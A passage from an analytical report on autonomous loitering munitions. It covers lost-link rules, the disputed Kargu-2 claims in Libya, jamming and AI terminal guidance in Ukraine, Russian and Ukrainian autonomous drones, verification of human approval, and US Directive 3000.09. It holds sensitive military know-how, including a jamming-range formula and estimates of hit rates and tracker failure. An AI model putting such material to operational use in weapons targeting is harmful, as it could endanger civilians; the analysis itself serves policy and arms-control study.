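| Continue only an attack that the operator has approved | A brief outage in the dive does not waste the munition | The operator cannot wave off if a civilian appears |
| Circle and wait | Brief outages do little harm | The battery runs out and the munition falls wherever it was circling |
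| Return to the launch point | The crew may recover the munition | It carries a warhead towards the crew, or flies away if the routine fails |
| Fly to a preset point and end the flight there | The user can choose empty ground before launch | People may have moved there, or a position error may lead the munition elsewhere |
| End the flight at once | The munition flies the shortest distance unsupervised | Brief outages destroy munitions, which fall on whatever is below |
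| Wait, then fly to a preset point and end the flight | Brief outages do little harm and the flight has a final limit | Each stage adds software that can fail and needs battery power in reserve |

The last option seems the best general rule for a munition that needs human authorisation, provided that a separate timer and geofence can end the flight if the routine never starts. It gives the link time to recover without letting the munition search indefinitely. An army that expects heavy jamming will object that the rule lets the enemy turn away most of the army's munitions. That is a real military disadvantage, but letting the munition choose and attack a target instead removes the human approval its users were relying on.

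Designers can reduce the conflict by setting different time limits for striking and for flying. A munition that has not received approval could lose its ability to strike within a second of losing the link, but keep flying for 30 seconds or more while it tries to reconnect. Over the 840 m, it could still crash in the wrong place, but it would be much less likely to attack the wrong target.

A lost-link rule is harder to set for an approved dive, because a small munition may lose its line of sight to the operator as it descends behind buildings. The Army's Switchblade requirements do not include a wave-off in the last four seconds, so continuing the dive if the link fails then may not take any control away from the operator. If the link fails earlier, the operator loses a chance to stop the strike, so breaking off is the safer rule.

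## Kargu-2 in Libya: attack without a data link

A munition that can find and attack a target without a data link does not need to break off its attack when the link fails. The best-known claim that an army has used such a weapon against soldiers concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead, in Libya in 2020. The claim rests on two sentences in a 548-page report by the Panel of Experts on Libya, published by the United Nations (2021).

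### What the Panel wrote

In spring 2020 the Government of National Accord, which Türkiye supported, broke out of Tripoli and drove back forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions, then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called, in effect, a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

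The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do. A munition that does not require a link may still have one, so an operator could have watched by video and approved every strike. The "or" in the sentence about the attacks leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, remotely piloted drone made any particular strike. The Panel's list of arms transfers also includes a Harpy, which never needs a link and would fit the description without special programming.

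The Panel did not say where or when the Kargu-2 attacks happened, or how many there were. Many accounts, including Bode and Watts's, put them in March 2020, but that is when the government announced its offensive. The Panel wrote only that the attacks came "subsequently", and said it identified the Kargu-2 transfer on 27 May.

The Panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but these are losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. James Vincent's article for The Verge places the casualties among Haftar's forces, and Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the article as a teaching case. Bode and Watts also treat the phrase as a hint of human harm. Pantsir crews may well have died, but the Panel did not report it.

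The Panel's largest omission is how the weapons selected their targets. Without a data link, a munition could fly to coordinates a person has entered, keep tracking an object a person has selected, or search for and select a target itself. Only a weapon that selects its own target is autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The word "find" and the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems" suggest that the Panel meant this kind of weapon, but it described no search area, time limit or target profile.

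The claim's sourcing is also unclear. A general note covers the whole passage and lists confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, published studies, social media and the Panel's own analysis, so readers cannot tell which supports the claim. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reported that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote follows the next sentence, which is about jamming. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic.

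The evidence is thin partly because the Panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. To find Türkiye in breach, it had to show that Kargu-2s had reached Libya, not which mode they flew in. Türkiye also gave the Panel no detailed answers about its arms shipments.

### The weapon

The Turkish defence company STM makes the Kargu-2, which Turkish forces have used since 2018. According to STM's description in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), the drone weighed about 7 kg and had a top speed of 72 km/h, an endurance of 30 minutes and a range of 5 km.

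The radio probably sets that range, because STM's later brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, gives a "communication range" of 6.5 km, or 10 km with an external antenna. In half an hour at 72 km/h, the aircraft could fly up to 36 km in still air. A Kargu-2 that did not need its link could therefore reach an area about 52 times as large as one confined to 5 km. That would be an advantage in chasing a retreating convoy, but its users would know much less about who else was on the road.

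STM designed the weapon for use against people as well as vehicles. Its text, reproduced in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), lists "vehicle, person etc." as example targets. STM's current brochure, *KARGU*, describes a 1.4 kg anti-personnel warhead with 840 metal fragments. A proximity fuze detonates the warhead near the target.

Before the UN report, STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and onboard software to detect, track and classify objects. Bode and Watts describe a 2018 promotional video in which the drone appears to identify a parked pick-up truck and then hits it. The video also advertises a fire-and-forget attack on coordinates that the operator enters, so STM's "autonomous" did not always mean that the weapon selected the target.

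A pick-up would be a poor target profile for Libya. The Panel recorded a ship unloading more than 500 four-wheel-drive vehicles in Benghazi in January 2020. These were suitable for conversion into "technicals", light trucks with mounted weapons. A mounted gun would help software tell a technical from a civilian pick-up, but a truck carrying supplies for Haftar's forces might not have one.

STM also listed "in-flight mission abort and emergency self-destruction". The abort needs a working link, but STM's description does not specify whether self-destruction also needs a command or triggers automatically when the link fails. Based on STM's public material, the only certain limit on a Kargu-2 attacking without a link is its battery.

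### The denials

Hakan Güleryüz, then STM's chief executive, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. A company spokesperson called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified". İsmail Demir, who headed Türkiye's defence industry agency, also rejected the report's claim. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order.

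Güleryüz's denial is about what the weapon can do, while Demir's is about how soldiers use it. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Demir also acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Güleryüz said that STM's software could tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. His denial therefore depends on a required button press, which is much easier to change than a sensor or an airframe.

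STM changed its marketing after the UN report. The 2021 brochure limits autonomy to navigation and describes the strike as "fully performed by the operator". Bode and Watts think the company most likely changed its language and not the weapon. The brochure gives this view some support because it also advertises KERKES, an add-on that lets STM's drones carry out missions without GPS or the radio link an operator would need to perform a strike. KERKES may be meant only for reconnaissance, but the brochure sets no such limit.

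The current Kargu brochure no longer contains the general assurance about strikes. It mentions "man-in-the-loop control" only for an optional seeker that homes in on radio signals. STM has also returned to the language of autonomy. When it announced a live-fire test in which a swarm of Kargus with anti-personnel warheads communicated with one another, Güleryüz called the test a new threshold in Türkiye's "autonomous warfare" capability. These changes make STM's 2021 wording weak evidence about the weapon's limits, though they don't prove what happened in 2020.

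### How analysts have read the episode

Campaigners took the report as confirmation. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* says the report "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the age of autonomous warfare has arrived but adds "or so it would seem".

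Vincent interviewed two specialists who disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the report "heavily implies" that machine-learning software was used in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said outsiders did not know whether it had done so. He added that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Bode and Watts reach much the same conclusion as McDonald, and the Panel's wording does not support a stronger one.

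Other experts told Vincent that an autonomous attack would not be news even if it had happened, since Harpy has been able to make one for decades. Kallenborn replied that image-recognition software might mistake a child in the street for a soldier, whereas Harpy targets powerful radars, which children do not carry. He is right that the two weapons carry different risks, because a weapon that searches for people may encounter hundreds of civilians in a single flight.

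Later writers still treat the question as open. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, writes that early autonomous models "may have been used" in Libya, and Kallenborn still called the claim an allegation in 2025. In June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats that report's headline, which rules out an earlier case in Libya. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the test as the first publicly reported case, if confirmed. These accounts reflect judgements about how weak the Libyan evidence is and add no new evidence about Libya.

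### How an autonomous strike could be proved

After an air strike on Tripoli's military academy in January 2020, a Libyan technical committee identified a Chinese laser-guided missile from its fragments. Investigators could identify a Kargu-2 in the same way, but the fragments would not show whether a person or the weapon itself selected the target. As Kallenborn told Vincent, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

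In his 2025 article, Kallenborn proposes two hardware checks. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably operated autonomously, and one with no specialised AI chip very probably did not. Neither check would help with a Kargu-2, because the standard model has a radio and recognition software. Investigators would expect to find both in the wreck whether or not an operator had approved the strike.

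A recent Russian drone attack left better physical evidence than the Kargu-2 case. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that the drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and that specialists examined the wreckage. The Panel supplied no date, place, victims or wreck for the Kargu-2. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that an Nvidia minicomputer powered the Russian drone, but by Kallenborn's reasoning, the computer alone shows only that the drone may have been able to select a target.

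To establish what a particular munition did, investigators need its data or its operator's.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flight log | Whether an attack command arrived before the dive | The explosion may destroy it, or encryption may hide it |
| Mission settings | The mode, search area and target profile loaded before launch | An autonomous mode may have been available but not used |
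| Onboard video | What the camera saw and what the software marked as a target | It may not show whether a person approved |
| Recordings of radio signals | Whether the munition and ground station were in contact | Contact does not prove approval |
| Control-station record | What the operator saw and ordered, and when | The state under suspicion holds it |

A complete flight log with no attack command would be strong evidence of an autonomous strike, if the settings also ruled out a flight to preset coordinates. A log that breaks off early would prove little, because an operator might have sent the command later.

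Altmann, a physicist who works on disarmament, proposes that states record every attack by a remotely operated weapon. The control station would store the operator's video, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and commander. The weapon would keep its own record. Software would reduce each record to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Inspectors would collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. Months later they could ask for the full record of a particular strike, compute the hash again and check whether it matched.

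Altmann suggests that a munition that destroys itself should send its data to the control station just before the attack, which requires a working link. If the munition passes behind a building in its last seconds, the end of the record will be missing even if an operator approved the strike. Inspectors could allow for this by requiring proof of approval but not an unbroken recording up to impact.

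A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the software computed the hash, but the record may have been false from the start. Altmann acknowledges that ways of cheating need further study. A state could also leave an autonomous attack out of its records. Inspectors would need their own list of strikes, compiled from wrecks, videos and witnesses, to notice the omission. The Panel published no such list for the Kargu-2.

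The scheme would nevertheless shift the burden of proof to the state. At present, critics have to prove that no human approved a strike, and fragments of the weapon may be their only evidence. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons without a link may leave no operator logs or video. Under Altmann's rule, a state that could not produce a record would have to explain why, and any record it produced would show how long the operator had looked at the target before approving the strike.

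Altmann notes that armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. If the Kargu-2's operators did so in Libya, Türkiye or its Libyan allies could release the recordings to support STM's denial. A few selected videos would show that operators approved the strikes they recorded, but only a complete set of recordings, checked against an independent list of attacks, could rule out autonomous strikes.

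## Ukraine: what jamming does to link-loss limits

Both armies in Ukraine jam drone radio links along much of the front, so a rule that ends a munition's flight when its link fails would stop a large share of attacks there. Small Wars Journal reports that flying without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine. The dispute is now about what a drone may attack after it loses its link.

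### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer drowns out the operator's commands with noise on the same frequencies. As a munition flies out, it moves away from its operator and often towards an enemy jammer, so the commands get weaker while the noise gets stronger. In open space, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator transmits with power *P*ₒ from a distance *d*, the jammer transmits with power *P*ⱼ, and the receiver can tolerate noise *M* times as strong as the commands. The munition then loses the link when its distance from the jammer falls below

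*d* × √(*P*ⱼ / (*M* × *P*ₒ))

If the operator is 10 km from the munition, the jammer has the same power as the operator's transmitter and *M* is 100, the link fails when the munition is 1 km from the jammer. With ten times the power, the jammer breaks the link at 3.2 km. Hills, buildings and directional antennas change these distances, and the enemy can also jam the video at the operator's end. But a jammer beside the target will usually break the link late in the flight, when the operator most needs to see. The outage then lasts as long as the munition stays close, so the longer link timers that help with brief, random outages help little here.

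TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* adds that the link's transmissions can alert the enemy to the drone and let the enemy locate and attack its operator.

Estimates of Ukraine's drone losses are rough. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, put them at about 10,000 a month in May 2023. In February 2025 they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot flies by video, failed to reach their targets. Neither figure isolates jamming, because drones are also lost when pilots make mistakes, parts break or soldiers shoot them down.

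The best-known estimate of what terminal guidance adds comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It puts the success rate at 10 to 20% for drones under manual control and 70 to 80% for drones that can fly the last stretch by themselves. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs on average 6.7 drones per hit without the software and 1.3 with it. These are field estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, and crews may save the better drones for easier targets. Still, even half of that improvement would matter a great deal to an army short of soldiers and munitions.

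### Finishing an attack and starting a new one

With terminal guidance, the operator selects an object in the video. The software stores its appearance, finds it again in each new frame and steers towards it. Ukraine's defence ministry says in *AI-driven army* that this lets the drone lock on to a target and engage it despite electronic warfare. A person has chosen the target, but nobody can call off the strike if the link then fails.

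A drone that searches after the link fails, by contrast, compares whatever its camera sees with a stored target profile and attacks the first good match. The ICRC would class only the searching drone as an autonomous weapon.

The CSIS hit rates are evidence only for the first function, since they concern drones that reach a target more reliably rather than choose one. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until now both sides had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. According to *Ukranian Drones*, a feature on Ukrainian drone makers, drones under full human control are still far more common than semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds.

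### Russia's Lancet, V2U and Molniya

The Lancet is a winged loitering munition with a camera and a video link, and Russia has used it mainly against artillery, air-defence systems and vehicles. Its maker, ZALA, advertises a flight time of about 40 minutes and a range of about 40 km for the Lancet-3. Of the weapons in their 2023 catalogue, Bode and Watts found references to AI only for the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. ZALA has claimed that the Lancet can find and hit a "given" target by itself, which could mean a particular object or anything of a particular type. If the Lancet has locked on before the link fails, it can probably finish the attack. What it is programmed to do if the link fails earlier is not public.

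The V2U, a smaller winged Russian drone, appeared in 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence says it uses onboard AI to search for and select targets, and navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images. That would make it an autonomous weapon, but the description comes from Russia's enemy and does not specify any limit on search area or time.

In 2026, Russia launched cheap winged drones called Molniyas at the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza, investigators found that some of the wrecks had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. One of these drones killed three civilians near a petrol station on 6 July. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

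By Kallenborn's reasoning, the missing antennas are better evidence of autonomy than the computers are. The drone could still have been flying to fixed coordinates, so investigators also examined the software. The data was not encrypted, and they found terrain images for navigation and, they say, code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe the operator programs in a location, such as a petrol station, and the drone picks the final target there, such as a propane tank.

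Even so, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and did not reach the petrol station. Ukrainian officials supplied the technical findings. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, but the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Independent engineers should still examine the code.

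A Molniya of this kind has no link, so a rule triggered by link loss would never apply to it. Any limit on such a weapon has to work from launch.

### Ukraine's Saker Scout, guidance modules and "Terminator" test

The Saker Scout is a Ukrainian quadcopter that finds targets for other weapons and can drop small bombs, so it is not strictly a loitering munition. New Scientist reported in October 2023 that it could carry 3 kg about 12 km. Its maker claimed that the software recognised 64 types of Russian military object and that the drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. The stated targets were equipment, but an attack on a truck also endangers anyone inside.

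Machine-vision modules for FPV drones are much more common. They generally leave the choice of target to the pilot and take over for the approach. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Мартищенко's article for Radio Svoboda, quotes a Ukrainian user who says the AI can see a target from a kilometre away, even when the pilot cannot, and guide the drone to it. The pilot may then be approving a box on the screen rather than an object they have recognised. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has gone further and trained software to search for stationary targets.

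Ukraine has also used a lost-link rule in a planned strike. After its attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, the SBU, Ukraine's security service, said that some drones that lost their signal had switched to AI, continued along a set route and struck designated targets. People had chosen the aircraft in advance, and bombers parked on a military airfield are among the easiest targets to distinguish from civilian objects.

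The "Terminator" test had much looser limits. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, said that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut, then switched to a mode that attacked anything they recognised in a set area. There was no video and no way to intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Human pilots flying other drones later found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

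Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence for the test, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. His account leaves out what happened to the rest of the ten drones. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that it is unclear how well the drones chose and hit targets compared with human pilots.

| System | Behaviour without a link | Known limits | Attacks on people |
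|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Can probably finish an attack after locking on; earlier behaviour not public | About 40 minutes of flight, according to its maker | Mainly used against equipment, which may have a crew |
| V2U | Searches for and selects targets, according to Ukrainian intelligence | No published area or time limit | Target profiles not public |
| Molniya with minicomputer | Has no operator link and picks its final target | A programmed place | Killed three civilians; reportedly trained to recognise objects |
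| Saker Scout | Can find and attack targets, according to its maker | A range of about 12 km | Stated profiles are of equipment |
| Ukrainian guidance modules | Finish an attack on a target that the pilot selected | The selected target, if tracking holds | Depends on what the pilot selects |
| "Terminator" quadcopters | Attacked whatever they recognised | A set area | Reportedly killed soldiers |

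### What Ukraine officially allows

In August 2026, UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, reported that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both may be true if the ministry has working rules for its forces but no public policy setting out exceptions, tests or penalties. An interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* mentions a digital ministry white paper that has no legal force and aims not to limit military AI.

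Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy", and Euromaidan Press reports his assurance that a human still makes the final decision. But he also told Reuters in June that AI could eventually outpace people, whose involvement would then slow decisions down (Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026)).

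Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, was much keener on removing the operator. In Kramer's May profile of him, *Enter the killer robots*, he called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", while his aides said the technology focused mostly on military equipment, not soldiers. In June he described the next step as cheap drones that search for and destroy targets, according to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*.

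President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July. At the end of that month, in the interview *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Fedorov disclosed that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said it was not in mass production, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from the tests. Such strikes are hard to reconcile with a rule that a person must verify the target, unless the ministry exempts tests or counts the choice of area as verification. Fedorov has since left government work for a venture called "Army of Robots" (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

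The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, drawing on CSIS, reports that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions at any time, but an override requires a working link.

### Zones for autonomous attack

Ukraine has published no rule that designates zones where drones may attack autonomously. Soldiers use "kill zone" to mean the ground along the front where drones can hit anyone who moves, but the term is not legal permission to attack everything inside that area.

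An authorised zone is nevertheless close to what Kokhanovskyy described. TWZ calls such areas "kill boxes" and suggests that an army could assign one to each drone, set the target types before launch and have the drone return or destroy itself if it finds nothing. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that geography makes the difference, because a commander can more easily assume on an emptied stretch of front than in a city that anyone moving is hostile. Smith also points out that mistakes by Ukrainian drones would mostly kill Ukrainian civilians, which gives Kyiv a reason for restraint.

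The size of the zone then matters. Reuters puts the front at 1,200 km, and Fedorov's interviewer describes a kill zone deeper than the roughly 29 km reach of a standard artillery shell. A strip 29 km deep along the whole front would cover about 35,000 square km, more than Belgium. No commander can vouch for everyone in an area that large. Permission to attack within a one-square-km box that a reconnaissance drone has watched all morning is far easier to justify, provided that it expires before the information goes out of date.

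Even in a small zone without civilians, some people are protected. Software that recognises human shapes may not distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or surrendering, or from a medic. The munition may also attack the side that launched it, since infantry positions near the front are close together and change hands.

### The case against shutting down

The military argument starts from what an army loses when a mission is aborted. TWZ notes that a drone cannot complete its mission if it circles or flies back after losing its link. If it has to shut down, the army loses the drone as well. An enemy can learn the link-loss rule by watching what jammed drones do, and can then protect a headquarters, a gun or a whole column by switching on a jammer.

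A rule hurts a side even more when the other side doesn't obey it. If Ukraine's drones stop when Russia jams them and Russia's drones carry on, Ukraine needs more drones and more pilots for the same effect. The pilots have to work close enough to keep a link, where Russian drones can find them. If an outnumbered army accepts this disadvantage, more of its soldiers may die and, if it loses ground, more civilians may die under occupation. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that states facing an existential threat will use whatever means they can.

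Shutting down a drone when it loses its link does not guarantee safety, because the warhead still lands somewhere, while a drone that flies on may hit the tank its pilot selected. The shutdown rule is supposed to keep a person in control, but that person may not be exercising much judgement. Hoskins calls the human in the loop an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to the software.

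Other ways to keep control also have drawbacks. Satellite links are too bulky or expensive for most small drones, and the enemy can shoot down relay aircraft. Fibre-optic cable, which Ukraine also uses, is impossible to jam, but the drone has to carry the spool, and the cable can snag or break.

### The case against permission to continue

Heavy jamming makes link loss routine, so permission to continue an attack without a link no longer applies only in emergencies. If 70% of drones lose their link before impact, a rule that requires human control "unless the link fails" lets 70% of attacks finish without it. The enemy can also end human control by switching on a jammer. An army may then see little reason to fit a radio, since a drone that never had a link costs less and behaves much like one that has lost it.

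The conditions that break the link also make mistakes more likely. Satellite navigation often fails in the same places, so the drone may be unable to determine whether it is still inside its permitted area. Smoke, camouflage and damaged vehicles make objects harder to recognise, and an operator cannot correct a recognition error once the link is lost. The GZERO interview describes human control as a safety measure as well as an ethical one, because object recognition has gone wrong in practice.

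The law requires an army to cancel a mistaken attack only when doing so is feasible, so an army that gives up the means to cancel can always say afterwards that cancelling was not feasible. Bode and Watts therefore want states to keep direct, real-time human assessment of specific targets as a "firewall" for compliance with the law. Hoskins's criticism does not really answer them. If pilots approve strikes too readily, the remedy is to give them more time and better images, since removing them eliminates even that weak check.

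Obeying a limit that the enemy ignores may also have some value. It keeps a state's drones from hitting its own troops and citizens, and a state that abandons the limit in war will find it hard to demand it from others later. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will completely end targeting by humans, and the Zaporizhzhia attacks suggest that her fear is reasonable.

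Neither argument is enough to decide what every munition should do when it loses its link, because the consequences of stopping depend on whether a person has already chosen the target. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, and 70 lose the link, 40 of them after the operator has selected a target. Of the munitions that continue, suppose 75% hit something.

| Rule when the link fails | Munitions that continue | Expected hits |
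|---|---|---|
| End the flight | 30 | About 23 |
| Continue only against the chosen target | 70 | About 53 |
| Continue, and search if there is no chosen target | 100 | At most 75 |

The second rule recovers more than half of the lost hits without letting the software choose a target. The remaining 22 or so hits would come from attacks on objects that no person had selected, and 75% is probably too high for those attacks, since the munition first has to find a target. The military case against a complete shutdown is therefore much stronger than the case against a ban on searching.

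### Continuing only against the chosen target

This compromise dates back at least to the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which barred semi-autonomous weapons that lost communications from selecting new targets. Its usefulness in Ukraine depends on whether the operator can select the target before jamming breaks the link. In the earlier example, the weaker jammer breaks the link at 1 km, roughly the distance at which the user quoted by Radio Svoboda says the AI detects a target. The stronger one breaks it at 3.2 km, before the operator has a target to select, so the compromise has the same effect as a shutdown rule. The enemy can therefore defeat the compromise with a more powerful jammer, although such a jammer is easy to locate by its emissions and is itself a military objective.

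An early selection also means a long flight that nobody can stop. At 28 m/s, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover 1 km. The US Army's requirements for the Switchblade allow the operator to lose the ability to call off the attack for only the last four seconds, so an approval at 1 km may leave bystanders unprotected for nine times as long. A road that was empty when the link failed can have a bus on it half a minute later. An army could limit this risk by cancelling the attack if the drone does not reach the target within, say, ten seconds of losing the link. At the same speed, the drone could fly 280 m in that time.

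The tracker can also jump to another object. It predicts where the target will be in the next frame and looks for the best match nearby. If smoke or a building hides the target, the software has to search a growing area when the view clears, and it may settle on a similar vehicle. A dive makes this harder because the target's apparent size and shape keep changing. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

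The danger depends heavily on traffic. A truck moving at 15 m/s that disappears for three seconds can be anywhere within 45 m of where the camera last saw it, a circle of about 0.0064 square km. If other vehicles are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is inside the circle is about 1.3% on open land with two per square km, and about 72% in a busy town with 200 per square km. The tracker will not mistake every such vehicle for the truck, but a lock that is acceptable on a rural road may be unacceptable in a city.

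If the tracker jumps to another object, nobody has chosen what the drone hits. Such a strike is autonomous in effect, even though the army's records will show that an operator approved it.

Designers can make this less likely by forbidding the software to reacquire a target it has lost for more than a brief period. They can also require the drone to break off if the object no longer matches the type the operator selected, or if it is further from its last confirmed position than the target could have travelled. A drone that breaks off should make its warhead safe and then follow the ordinary lost-link rule. Each of these checks will stop some attacks on valid targets, particularly in smoke, which a defender can make cheaply. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) also discusses decoys as a defence now that jamming may be losing its effect.

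The software needs a threshold for how good a match must be, and TWZ expects armies to set it very differently depending on what is at stake for them. A state that wants others to believe its drones attack only chosen targets should therefore publish how often its trackers end up following the wrong object, both under jamming and in traffic. As with LOCAAS, showing that this rate is below 1% would take about 300 realistic trials without a mistake.

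The rule also needs a strict definition of "chosen". The person who programmed a Molniya to fly to a petrol station chose a place, and the drone reportedly selected the tank. Kokhanovskyy's team chose an area. If choosing a place or an area counts as choosing a target, the compromise permits almost everything it was meant to prevent. A workable definition would require the operator to have seen the specific object in recent video and selected it before the link failed. For strikes planned in advance, such as the one on the Russian bombers, it could instead require an identified object at a known position, and require the drone to break off if the object is not there.

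## The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and its 2026 revision

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, contains its own definition of a target that an operator has chosen, and this definition largely determines which American weapons need special approval. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first edition in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department replaced it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026. The directive is internal policy, not law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

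The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) appears to be the latest public edition of the directive. It covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The directive probably doesn't cover a drone that a pilot steers all the way into its target, but it does cover the same drone if its software can complete the final dive without the pilot.

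The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. If a person can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is still autonomous but counts as "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets by itself.

### Human judgement without a human in the loop

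The directive's central rule is that designers must leave room for commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to Michael Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, this does not require a person to approve each strike, although Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often say it does. Horowitz directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office during the 2023 revision. Even the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop*, published by the military's National Defense University, describes the directive as mandating human involvement in all engagements. The directive's text supports that reading only if planning a mission counts as involvement in every strike that follows.

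The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit, since a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship leaves no time for approvals, while a munition circling a village does. But such a flexible standard gives outsiders almost no way to show that a particular weapon fails to meet it.

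### Time and area

The clause closest to a timer and a geofence requires tests, training and doctrine to give the department "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intent. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

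The clause limits a search only by the commander's intention, so a nine-hour search over a whole province could comply just as a ten-minute search over a treeline could. Separate clauses require commanders to obey the law of war, which might rule out the longer search, but the directive itself sets no maximum duration or area.

It is also unclear when the limit applies. The glossary defines "unintended engagement" but not "engagement" itself. If an engagement begins with the dive, the clause barely restricts the search. If it begins at activation, when the ICRC thinks an attack begins, the clause covers the whole flight. The second reading makes more sense for a loitering munition because its dive lasts a few seconds and needs little limiting.

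A munition that has lost its link cannot receive operator input, so once it passes its limits it can only end the engagement. The directive does not specify whether it should then destroy itself, crash with the warhead disabled or fly home. Losing the link does not by itself require the munition to end the engagement. If a commander allows 20 minutes over four square km and the link fails after two minutes, an autonomous munition can keep searching for another 18 minutes without breaching the clause.

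### Failures, tampering and switching off

Weapons must be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The definition of failure includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a wrong strike by pointing out that the enemy caused it.

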